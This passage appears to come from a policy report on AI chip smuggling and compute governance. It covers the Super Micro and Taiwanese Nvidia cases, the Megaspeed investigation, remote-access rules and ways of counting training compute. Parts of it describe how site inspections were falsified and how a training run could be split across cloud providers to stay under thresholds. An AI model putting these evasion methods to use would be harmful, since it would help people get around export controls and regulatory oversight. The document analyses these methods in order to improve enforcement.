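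His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, but whether he agreed to cooperate is not public. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027, which leaves time for him to testify against Liaw first. Prosecutors often postpone a cooperating witness's sentencing for that reason, but the date alone does not prove that he is cooperating.

Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count. Chang had not appeared in court by October, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

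The court moved Liaw's trial to March 2027, a change that Rubenfeld (2026) reported in June in *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Liaw's lawyer had told the court that a grand jury had ordered Super Micro to hand over documents, and that some of them might help the defence. In October, Tom's Hardware nonetheless gave the trial date as 2 November 2026.

### What Super Micro's own reviews found

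Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, told investors that the company was a victim. This is consistent with the charges, since prosecutors say the defendants deceived the compliance team. But the company made the sales, and its shareholders have sued it, alleging that it concealed how much it depended on illicit trade with China.

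In August 2026 an investigation led by Super Micro's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. This finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its rules. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that the company published few details.

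An earlier inquiry also found no evidence that anybody had tried to get round export controls. A board member led it after the accounting firm EY resigned in 2024 while auditing Super Micro, and it examined 11 export transactions. Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, so it would have been under way during the inquiry, and Liaw was on the same board.

Eleven transactions is a small sample. If one export deal in ten had been part of a scheme, a random sample of 11 would have missed all of them about 31 percent of the time. A reviewer who did pick one of Company-1's orders would have found documents naming Company-1 as the end user, and would have had to look beyond the company's files to discover that the documents were false.

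### A false site check in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, announced charges over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The case is much smaller than the American one, but it may be the first time prosecutors anywhere have charged an Nvidia employee over chip smuggling, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. No court has yet tested the charges.

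Nvidia and Super Micro had rules that should have prevented the sale. A buyer had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document who would use the servers and for what, and promise not to resell them. For orders of more than about eight servers, staff from both companies had to visit the site where the machines would run.

In February 2025, two executives of the Taiwanese server vendor Flying Tiger Technology, both surnamed Chen, allegedly set out to get past these rules. They set up a company in Japan as a transit point and got Flying Tiger onto the approved list, though prosecutors have not established how. Flying Tiger then ordered 130 servers, supposedly to run in space it rented from Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese data-centre operator.

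Flying Tiger had not rented enough space, and Chief Telecom did not have the electricity or the network capacity for 130 such servers. With eight chips each, the servers would hold 1,040 chips and need about 1.5 megawatts, even at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier for an H100. A B300 draws more. The defendants allegedly knew about the shortfall and hid it.

In September 2025 a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office named Chang, who is not the Chang in the American case, visited Chief Telecom with one of the accused Super Micro employees. Colleagues who knew nothing of the plan went with them. Chang then told Nvidia's executives that the site inspection was complete and asked them to approve the order, but allegedly did not tell them that the site could not hold the servers. Anyone who checked Chang's diary or asked the colleagues would have found that the visit had taken place.

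Super Micro agreed to sell all 130 servers, and 74 of them reached China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. The other 56 were supposed to go to Japan, but Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them, as Taipei Times (2026) reports. Super Micro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two employees.

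### Why some reports count eight defendants and others nine

Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people over the exports and a ninth in a related case about money. A tenth, one of the two Chens, is wanted but had not been indicted when prosecutors announced the charges. The prosecutors did not publish full names, but Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives surnames and positions. The table combines these with the details in The Business Times.

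| Defendant | Position | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Distribution manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Told Nvidia the site check was complete |
| Lin | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Helped make it look as if Flying Tiger had leased enough space |
| Wang | Sales manager, Super Micro Taiwan | Told a trading company about the servers and agreed to share the proceeds |
| Lu | Chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor | Found a Chinese buyer when the first buyer could not pay |
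| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Helped make it look as if Flying Tiger had leased enough space |
| Yu | Head of a customs-clearance firm | Helped with the shipments |
| Another Wang | Head of Long Wins, a trading company | Arranged a second Chinese buyer; his firm exported 34 servers |
| Chen | President of Flying Tiger | Planned the resale |
| Ho (related case) | Head of Quintai Electronics | Issued false invoices to hide where the money went |

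A careful seller who called the distributor, the data centre and the customs agent to check Flying Tiger's story could have received all three answers from people who were allegedly part of the scheme. Several confirmations are little better evidence than one if the people giving them are working together.

### Why Taiwan charged forgery and breach of trust

Prosecutors have accused the eight of forgery and breach of trust, but not of any export offence. Taiwan has its own export controls and has tightened them in recent years, but breaking American export rules is not a crime there. The United States claims jurisdiction over Nvidia's chips wherever they go. Taiwanese courts apply Taiwanese criminal law, so prosecutors had to find something in the scheme that is illegal in Taiwan.

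The false end-user documents supported the charge of forgery. Breach of trust is the crime of betraying an employer or client whose interests one has a duty to protect. It carries up to five years in prison, the sentence prosecutors want for Chang of Nvidia and three others. Conspiring to break American export controls carries up to 20 years.

This makes the suppliers the victims. When prosecutors listed the harm, they mentioned higher compliance costs for companies and damage to Taiwan's international image. The offence does not include China's gain in computing power, which the American rules are meant to prevent. So the charges would be hard to bring if the supplier had been willing. If Nvidia's executives had known where the servers were going and approved the order anyway, it is difficult to see whom Chang would have betrayed.

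Ho, Lin and Lu also face charges under Taiwan's securities law. They allegedly used the false invoices to take NT$39.16 million, a little over US$1 million, out of Albatron, which would be a crime whatever the company was selling.

Other governments face the same problem. Singapore has also used fraud law, charging three men in 2025 over alleged false statements to server suppliers. The European Union's export list does not cover this trade either, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026). A country with no applicable export offence can still punish lies told in the course of a deal, but a broker who buys openly from a seller that asks no questions may not have to lie.

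### Faked evidence and false reports

The defendants in the American case allegedly defeated inspections by changing what inspectors saw, while an employee in the Taiwanese case allegedly changed what his company was told about the inspection. Arriving unannounced, choosing machines at random and asking to see them running can help inspectors detect fake evidence, but these techniques don't help if the person who writes the report wants the sale to go through.

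The remedy for false reports is to assign the reporting to someone who gains nothing from the sale. Nvidia and Super Micro sent other staff to Chief Telecom, but Chang and his alleged accomplice went too, and their colleagues apparently did not know what to look for. It might have been enough to ask how many megawatts the customer had reserved and whether the electricity supplier, which had no stake in the sale, could confirm the amount, since Chief Telecom's project manager could have lied about it.

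The American case had elements of both methods, since prosecutors also mention a friendly auditor. In both cases the customer had no data centre to run the servers in, so someone made one up. Checking that a data centre exists before the sale is easier than finding the servers afterwards.

Neither supplier accepts that its checks were at fault. After the first arrests in Taiwan, Jensen Huang said Nvidia explained the rules rigorously and Super Micro needed to improve. Super Micro replied that its policies were in line with those of companies like Nvidia and called for industry-wide solutions. Checks shared between companies can be weaker than they look, because each company may assume the other has been thorough.

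### How insiders differ from outside smugglers

Hsu could only guess what would satisfy Lenovo, but an insider knows which orders trigger an inspection, which documents the compliance team reads and who has to sign. He may also be one of the signatories. Prosecutors in Keelung call Chang the key figure because he was responsible for authorising the release of the B300s. Liaw, as a founder and director, far outranked the compliance staff who had stopped the shipments.

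Colleagues also assume that an insider is honest. They usually believe a manager who has visited a site and says it is suitable, whereas a stranger would have to prove it. This trust can survive earlier trouble. Liaw left Super Micro while regulators were investigating its accounts, returned as a consultant in 2021 and was back on the board by the end of 2023.

Most of what the insiders allegedly did looks like ordinary sales work. Sales managers are supposed to find large customers, help them with paperwork and argue for a share of scarce chips. They also arrange auditors' visits to customers and ask compliance staff to release delayed orders. An honest manager with an impatient client would send many of the same emails, so an enforcer who looked only at these acts would suspect many innocent people.

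The difference is what the manager knew and whether he was paid on the side. Both are easier to establish from private messages and bank records than from company files. The defendants in the American case allegedly discussed delivery addresses in China on encrypted messaging apps. In Taiwan, prosecutors had the false invoices to work from. Investigators generally need a court order to get such records, and by the time they have grounds for one, many of the servers may be gone.

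A company can see some warning signs earlier if it records every hold that a sales executive asks compliance to lift, and has someone outside sales review any customer for whom this happens repeatedly. One request means little, but repeated requests are much harder to explain when nobody independent has seen the customer's data centre.

### Why insiders take the risk

Money is the only motive prosecutors allege in either case, but the alleged arrangements differed. The Chen who is still at large allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resale of the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. Even an older B200 server could sell for well above that in China, so the sum is probably his profit and not the full price. Lin and Wang of Super Micro allegedly agreed to share proceeds from the resale, which is closer to a bribe than to a sales commission.

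Liaw had no obvious need for such a payment. He controlled Super Micro shares worth $464 million, according to The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*. A one percent rise in the share price would have made him $4.6 million richer, and a customer who spends $2.5 billion helps the share price. Prosecutors say the defendants acted to increase sales. If that is right, Liaw's interests largely matched those of the company he is accused of deceiving, and a search of his bank account for bribes would have found nothing. With an executive like this, there is little difference between an insider and a company that breaks the rules.

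Commission and sales targets can have a weaker version of the same effect on ordinary staff. A salesman can help smugglers without joining a conspiracy, by not asking why a small reseller suddenly needs 130 of the most advanced servers on the market.

No known AI chip case involves an insider who acted from conviction, but there is one in the history of nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an engineering firm in Amsterdam that served Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister. He went home at the end of 1975 with knowledge of Urenco's centrifuge designs, which became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. A check for unexplained wealth would not have identified him at the time, because he was acting to help his country get the bomb.

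Coercion would be even harder to detect. A government could threaten an employee's relatives, or a broker could threaten to expose an earlier bribe. To an outsider, the employee would seem to be acting just like a colleague who was after money. The difference matters to enforcers mainly because a coerced employee has a reason to ask for help, if there is someone safe to ask.

### Insiders at cloud providers and inspectorates

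An insider at a cloud provider could help evade the controls without shipping anything. Whether a foreign data centre has passed the American limit on remote access depends on who its customers are, who owns them and how much they use. An account manager who recorded a false owner could keep a Chinese customer from being counted toward that limit. In Taiwan, customs officers stopped 56 servers after the checks at Nvidia and Super Micro had failed. Rented computing power does not pass through customs, so officers there could not catch what the provider's own checks missed.

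No cloud employee is publicly known to have done this. The closest case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres. Ding copied the information while he was building an AI business in China. He did not give anybody access to chips, but his case shows that a cloud company's staff may have interests in a country that the rules are meant to exclude.

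A corrupt inspector could do more damage than a corrupt salesman, because other people rely on inspectors to catch corrupt salesmen. He could approve a site he had not examined, or reveal when his colleagues were coming. For example, John Beliveau, an agent of the United States Navy's criminal investigation service, pleaded guilty in 2013 to taking bribes from a Singapore-based contractor that supplied American ships in Asian ports. In return, he gave the contractor confidential reports on his agency's fraud investigation into it, so it could prepare for the investigators' next steps.

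The danger would grow under a treaty such as the one Scher and colleagues propose, because a government could put far more pressure on an inspector than a smuggler can. Sending inspectors from several countries together, and telling them late where they are going, would reduce what any one of them could give away.

### Insiders who report violations

Insiders' knowledge makes them both dangerous and the best witnesses. A warehouse worker knows that the servers are dummies, and a compliance officer remembers who asked for a hold to be lifted. Operation Gatekeeper depended on a tip and an informer. By contrast, Wang of Super Micro allegedly found out about the illegal resale, told his colleague Lin that he knew, and then agreed to share the money.

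People who report a colleague have often fared badly. Frits Veerman, who worked with Khan in Amsterdam, told his superiors in the 1970s that he suspected Khan of spying. They did not act on it, and Veerman lost his job.

In April 2025 US Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of that sum would be $14 million to $42 million, comparable to the $21.2 million that the fugitive Chen allegedly made.

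An informant's reward depends on whether somebody can pay the fine. An employee of a large manufacturer could expect a substantial sum, but a worker in a broker's warehouse could not, because the broker's company is often an empty shell. A fixed payment for each seized shipment would suit that worker better, and the value of the chips would cover the cost. Even one percent of the value of the goods that agents detained in Operation Gatekeeper would have given an informant about $303,000.

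Money does not remove the legal risks of reporting from abroad. An employee in Taiwan who reports a shipment to BIS may be giving a foreign government his employer's confidential information about an export that is not a crime where he lives. Local law may give him little protection if the company dismisses him. Nvidia and Super Micro could offer some protection themselves through a reporting line that bypasses the local sales office and reaches someone who can stop a delivery.

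## Companies that buy or rent computing power abroad: the Megaspeed investigation

Prosecutors say that the Southeast Asian customer in the Super Micro case only pretended to need the servers. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, is harder to judge. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and rented computing power to Alibaba. American investigators have been investigating since 2024 whether some of the hardware also went to China. No government has announced charges against Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

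### Who owns Megaspeed and what it bought

Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company 7Road. It took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which relies on business filings. Shilov writes in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that 7Road has state investors. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the Office of Senator Cotton (2025) calls 7Road government-owned.

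Megaspeed's sole owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company registered in October 2023. Both companies list the same two officers, a director named Tan Yong Pong and a company secretary. Reporters who looked for Tan in October 2025 could not find him. The address of another company he owns led them to a co-working space that had no record of the company, as Cheong and Lim describe in *The Megaspeed Mystery* (2025).

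The register may not show who ran the business. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident unrelated to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, was a director only from March to November 2023, but the American authorities describe her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Singapore's police concluded that she had given them inaccurate information to play down her role. A know-your-customer check that relied only on the register would have identified Tan but not Huang.

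Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue grew from nothing to $294 million. But it reported spending only $844,555 in cash on investments in 2024. That figure would normally include any cash the company paid for its own servers, so most of the $3 billion was probably something else, such as hardware bought on credit or deposits with suppliers.

Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases differ because they count different things. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported by November 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* (2026). Those imports made Megaspeed the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Reuters later found contracts worth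 $13.3 billion in the company's internal documents, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The contracts include customer deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as orders, so the total may count some machines twice and does not measure what arrived.

Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system, which is far too much for a server with eight chips but plausible for the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 Blackwell chips that Megaspeed advertises. If the systems were GB200 NVL72s, the order for 440 covered about 31,700 chips at $48,000 each.

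An unnamed source told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance and took some of their assets as security, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The source called such arrangements common. In June 2024, for example, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (2026) reports. A pledge protects a customer who has paid for machines not yet running, and it also gives a Chinese company a claim on hardware it could not buy without an American licence.

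### What the American and Singaporean authorities suspect

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing signs that chips might be going to China. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June American officials and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. This chronology comes from a joint statement of 16 November 2026. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* (2026) describes the statement but reports no findings from the check.

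In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into several companies that bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police want to know whether the servers then went somewhere other than where the companies had declared. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so the possible offence is the false declaration. Its authorities learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only on the day of the June check, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026).

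On 12 November 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said police had found insufficient evidence that Huang made false declarations or committed related offences. They had reached that conclusion in February and let her leave the country with a stern warning about her misleading answers and a ban on returning. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

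The ministry added that it had never investigated Huang for espionage. American authorities suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, but Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion (Mint, 2026). Knowing whether she did might help to identify who wanted the chips, but would not reveal where they are.

Singapore's main difficulty is that much of the evidence is abroad. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said of a separate server case in CNA's *Probe on Nvidia exports* (2025). The ministry says that Super Micro has given it only limited cooperation, and that it has repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help but received little. Super Micro replies that it has been responsive and that Megaspeed was never its customer. Both accounts could be true, since the police are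 investigating several companies.

Another case, which Reuters describes as unrelated to Megaspeed, also involves a cloud business. Singapore has charged four people and four companies, three of them in the Aperia Group, with fraud over server purchases. The Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026) announced further charges that July, including money laundering. The charges remain unproven.

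On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added seven companies to its trade blacklist, the Entity List: Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata, four subsidiaries and Apex. It did not have to prove that any of them had diverted chips. For Apex, it cited a "significant risk" of involvement in smuggling, now or in future, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* (2026). The listing came 17 months after the end-use check, though blacklisting can be quick.

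Observers disagree about how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former American export controls official, said it would have almost no effect because the department had left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026) counters that another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. On that view, the listing matters because BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence.

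Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it has hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor* (2026). Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. Nvidia says it is cooperating with Congress and has answered Washington's request for documents. Shilov reports that in October 2025 Nvidia was still denying that Megaspeed had any ties to China. According to the American account, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier.

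### Three businesses with similar paperwork

A cloud company in Southeast Asia may buy Nvidia servers to use for local customers, rent to Chinese firms or send on to China. The orders look much the same in each case, and the differences appear after delivery.

| | Serving local customers | Renting to Chinese firms | Passing the chips on |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user on the order | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, falsely |
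| Likely source of money | Lenders, investors, local clients | Often advance payments from China | Advance payments from China |
| Where the chips are | In the declared data centre | In the declared data centre | In China or on the way there |
| Electricity use | Rises once the servers run | Rises once the servers run | Stays low |
| Customer accounts | Mostly local | Chinese companies or their subsidiaries | Few, or invented |
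| American law in late 2026 | Licence to import into five listed countries, with exemptions | Further licence above a set amount of computing power | Illegal without a licence for China |

The public evidence about Megaspeed best fits a business that rents out computing power. Apex's deposits, the agreement to supply Apex with computing power, and the projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are what one would expect from such a business. The documents that Reuters reviewed do not show any hardware reaching China, but they also don't identify the users of the computing power. A smuggler posing as a cloud company would want similar contracts.

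The evidence for diversion is mostly a mismatch between purchases and use. Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* also describes a 2024 presentation in which Megaspeed told investors about a large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding had advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips. This evidence is suggestive but thin, and Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations.

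Electricity records could settle part of the question. At $35,000 to $48,000 a chip, $4.6 billion buys roughly 96,000 to 131,000 chips. On the earlier assumption of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would draw about 130 to 180 megawatts when running, which an electricity company would almost certainly notice. If Megaspeed's data centres draw much less, the remaining chips are in storage, waiting for a connection or somewhere else, and inspectors can estimate how many there are. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would allow inspectors to make this comparison.

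But telling local customers from Chinese ones requires the provider's customer accounts, with the names of the people who own each customer and pay its bills. Power meters cannot show the difference, because a chip draws the same power whoever rents it.

A company may also run more than one of these businesses. If a provider rents out 9,000 chips and ships another 1,000 to China, its data centre will look busy and genuine to visitors. They would have to compare the serial numbers in the building with the supplier's sales records to learn that a tenth of the chips were missing.

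### What American law says about renting

BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not say whether the restriction covered chips that such an entity only rented. BIS now reads the restriction as covering them. The National Law Review points out that, on this reading, many of the rentals would have been illegal since 2023.

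Alibaba's agreement with Megaspeed was a rental of this kind, and Hindustan Times reports that Washington allowed such deals for years. Because of the investigation into Megaspeed, a smaller deal in Indonesia is a better example of lawful business. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the machines, and the newspaper reported no breach of the export rules. A new deal of that size would need a licence, because the chips have about seven times the computing power that a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without one.

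That limit, equal to 758 H100s, is small by the standards of the trade. Five of the cabinets Megaspeed advertises would exceed it. Apex's order for 440 systems, if they were such cabinets, would have been about a hundred times the limit.

The rule adds up computing power across data centres that share workloads, and it covers access through an intermediary. It also applies to chips installed before it took effect, but providers already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. A supplier breaks the rule if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which Jones Day says can mean being aware that such use is highly probable. A licence is also required when the rented chips train models for Chinese companies, even if those companies never log in. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media use to choose what people see.

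The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control remote access. A data-centre operator could cite that support to argue that Congress had never given BIS those powers.

### Avoiding a rule and evading it

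Avoidance means arranging a business so that a rule does not apply to it, while evasion means breaking the rule and concealing the violation. Nvidia avoided the first American limits by designing chips to fall just below them. The defendants in the Super Micro case are accused of evasion.

A useful test for telling avoidance from evasion is whether the arrangement would still work if the company described it fully to the regulator. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia in 2024 could have told BIS about the deal and cited the agency's own advice, but a company that rented them under a false owner's name could not. The distinction matters to an enforcer because avoidance calls for a better rule, while evasion calls for an investigation.

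The distinction is harder to apply to a developer who wants to stay under a training-compute threshold. Inspectors can count export-controlled chips, but the developer calculates its own compute total, and several of the choices in that calculation are open to dispute.

### How developers count training compute

One method starts from the model. Training takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers the model learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). BLOOM, a model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens:

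6 × 176 × 10⁹ × 366 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other method starts from the chips. BLOOM's developers used about 1.08 million hours on A100 chips, each doing some 150 trillion operations a second. With 3,600 seconds in an hour, that gives

1.08 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 150 × 10¹² ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second figure is about 50 percent higher. Much of the gap arises because the chips recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and the first method doesn't count that work. A developer could honestly report either figure, so if the threshold were 5 × 10²³, it could choose the first and stay below it.

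Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, can make a much larger difference. The small model picks up much of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. Suppose the large model has 400 billion parameters and took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Generating 100 billion tokens of answers, at about two operations per parameter per token, takes 8 × 10²² FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on those answers takes another 4.2 × 10²² FLOP.

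The small model's training compute is therefore 4.2 × 10²² if only its own training counts, 1.2 × 10²³ if writing the answers counts as well, and more than 2 × 10²⁵ if the large model's training does too. The last figure is nearly 500 times the first and twice the EU's threshold. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the generation of artificial training data, which suggests using the middle figure. Counting everything would put thousands of modest models whose developers bought access to a chatbot over the threshold, while a company could describe a very capable model as a small one if only the last step counted.

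Reusing an earlier model raises a similar problem. A developer who downloads a finished model and continues training it could argue that somebody else did the earlier work. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares companies that make small changes, but if the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a company could generally use up to 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for a whole new model, without taking on those duties.

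### One training run as 58 small jobs

A developer can also split training into smaller jobs. Developers regularly save a model's state during training in case a machine fails, and a later job can start from the saved state. RAND gives the example of BLOOM, whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, equal to 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each. On the 384 A100s that trained BLOOM, each job would have taken about two days.

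On the assumptions used earlier, a job of 10²² FLOP needs about 7,000 hours of H100 time, or 100 chips for three days. At $3 an hour, that costs $21,000, which is an ordinary purchase. If a developer ran several such jobs one after another at different cloud companies, each company would see one modest customer. Under the American rule on remote access, the data centres would count as linked if they shared the workload, but somebody would have to notice the sharing before the rule could be applied.

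Running the jobs one after another loses little efficiency but saves no time, so this method suits a patient developer with a modest target. Reaching the EU's threshold would take 1,000 such jobs, or more than eight years at three days each. A developer in a hurry would have to use larger jobs, which providers notice more easily, or run many at once over ordinary internet connections, as volunteer training networks do.

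### What pooled provider records could show

If cloud companies sent their records to one place, an analyst could look for customers with the same owner, payer or pattern of work. A job that starts at one company a few hours after a similar job ends at another is a reason to look further, especially if it happens many times. The size of the files transferred between the companies can also help show that a job has moved. The full saved state of the language model BLOOM took up 2.3 terabytes, and a provider can measure a transfer of that size without opening the file.

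But nobody can tell one long training run from 58 separate experiments by the number of chip-hours alone. University groups and companies routinely train dozens of small models with slightly different settings to see which works best. These jobs are also similar in size and may follow each other closely. A saved state passed from each job to the next is better evidence of a single run, though researchers also move large files for other reasons.

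Choosing a reporting floor involves a similar trade-off. Lowering the floor from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP would catch developers who use jobs slightly smaller than 10²² FLOP, but it would also require a report on every customer who spends about $2,100, including many students and start-ups.

Pooling records also puts companies' privacy at risk. A company's chip use can show when it started training its next model, how large the model is and whether an earlier attempt failed. Competitors would pay for that information, and a foreign intelligence service would want it for every company at once. Cloud providers often compete with their own customers, so providers should not see one another's records.

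A regulator could receive only coded customer names and learn the real ones after the records match. This would protect most customers' privacy, but providers would still need know-your-customer checks, because the codes match only if each provider has identified the same owner. Without those checks, a company that rents through ten subsidiaries would appear as ten unrelated customers.

### Know-your-customer proposals for cloud providers

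Banks have long had to identify their customers to detect money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. They argued that cloud access allows finer control than chip exports because a provider can limit or withdraw a service, while exported chips are hard to recall.

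In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. The Biden administration left office without completing the rule.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 puts part of the idea into effect through hardware suppliers. Before selling to a foreign data centre, a supplier is expected to obtain records of how the centre checks its customers and whether those customers have Chinese owners. According to The National Law Review, if the data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Unlike the 2024 proposal, these checks mainly concern who the customer is and how much computing power it gets, so they would not detect a company from an unrestricted country that was quietly exceeding a training-compute threshold.

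They also depend on suppliers that profit from the sale, and knowing a customer does not help much if the supplier sees no reason to refuse the order. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client in the Megaspeed case. According to The Information, Nvidia knew the customer well enough to introduce Huang to Alibaba in 2022, before the export controls.

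### How companies differ from brokers

A broker such as Hsu does little business besides the illegal trade, whereas Alibaba has a large cloud business with many reasons to rent chips, make advance payments and move equipment between countries. Any violation by such a large company would be a small part of its activity, and investigators would find it harder to detect among records of mostly lawful work, even if no one had tried to hide it.

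A large company also has much more to lose from a blacklisting, which can cut off software and spare parts as well as chips. Megaspeed falls between the two types. Its contracts were as large as a big company's, but it had only two listed officers and its owner was founded in 2023, so it would be easier to abandon than Alibaba.

With so much at stake, large companies have good reason to rely on ambiguity rather than lie. Forging a lease is a crime in many countries, and an employee may reveal it years later, whereas a lawyer can defend a disputed reading of "for an entity". Criminal export cases in the United States require proof that the defendant acted wilfully, which is difficult if the company followed the regulator's published advice. Alibaba responded to the blacklisting by denying that Apex had diverted chips, which left open whether its rentals were lawful, and promised to "seek all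 legal avenues".

Companies can also try to change the rules. Earlier in Trump's second term, his administration dropped proposed restrictions on Alibaba's cloud business. Democrats in the House of Representatives are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed. Lobbying is lawful, so enforcers cannot treat it as evidence of evasion, but it can delay or weaken controls.

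The most useful response to ambiguous rules is to ask companies for specific facts in writing: the number of chips, their serial numbers, the owner of each customer and the method used to count FLOP. A company can defend a favourable reading of a vague rule, but it can't defend a false serial number as a matter of interpretation. Written answers also protect honest companies, which can use them to show what they disclosed if BIS later changes its interpretation.

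## A state outside the controls: how Huawei obtained chips made by TSMC

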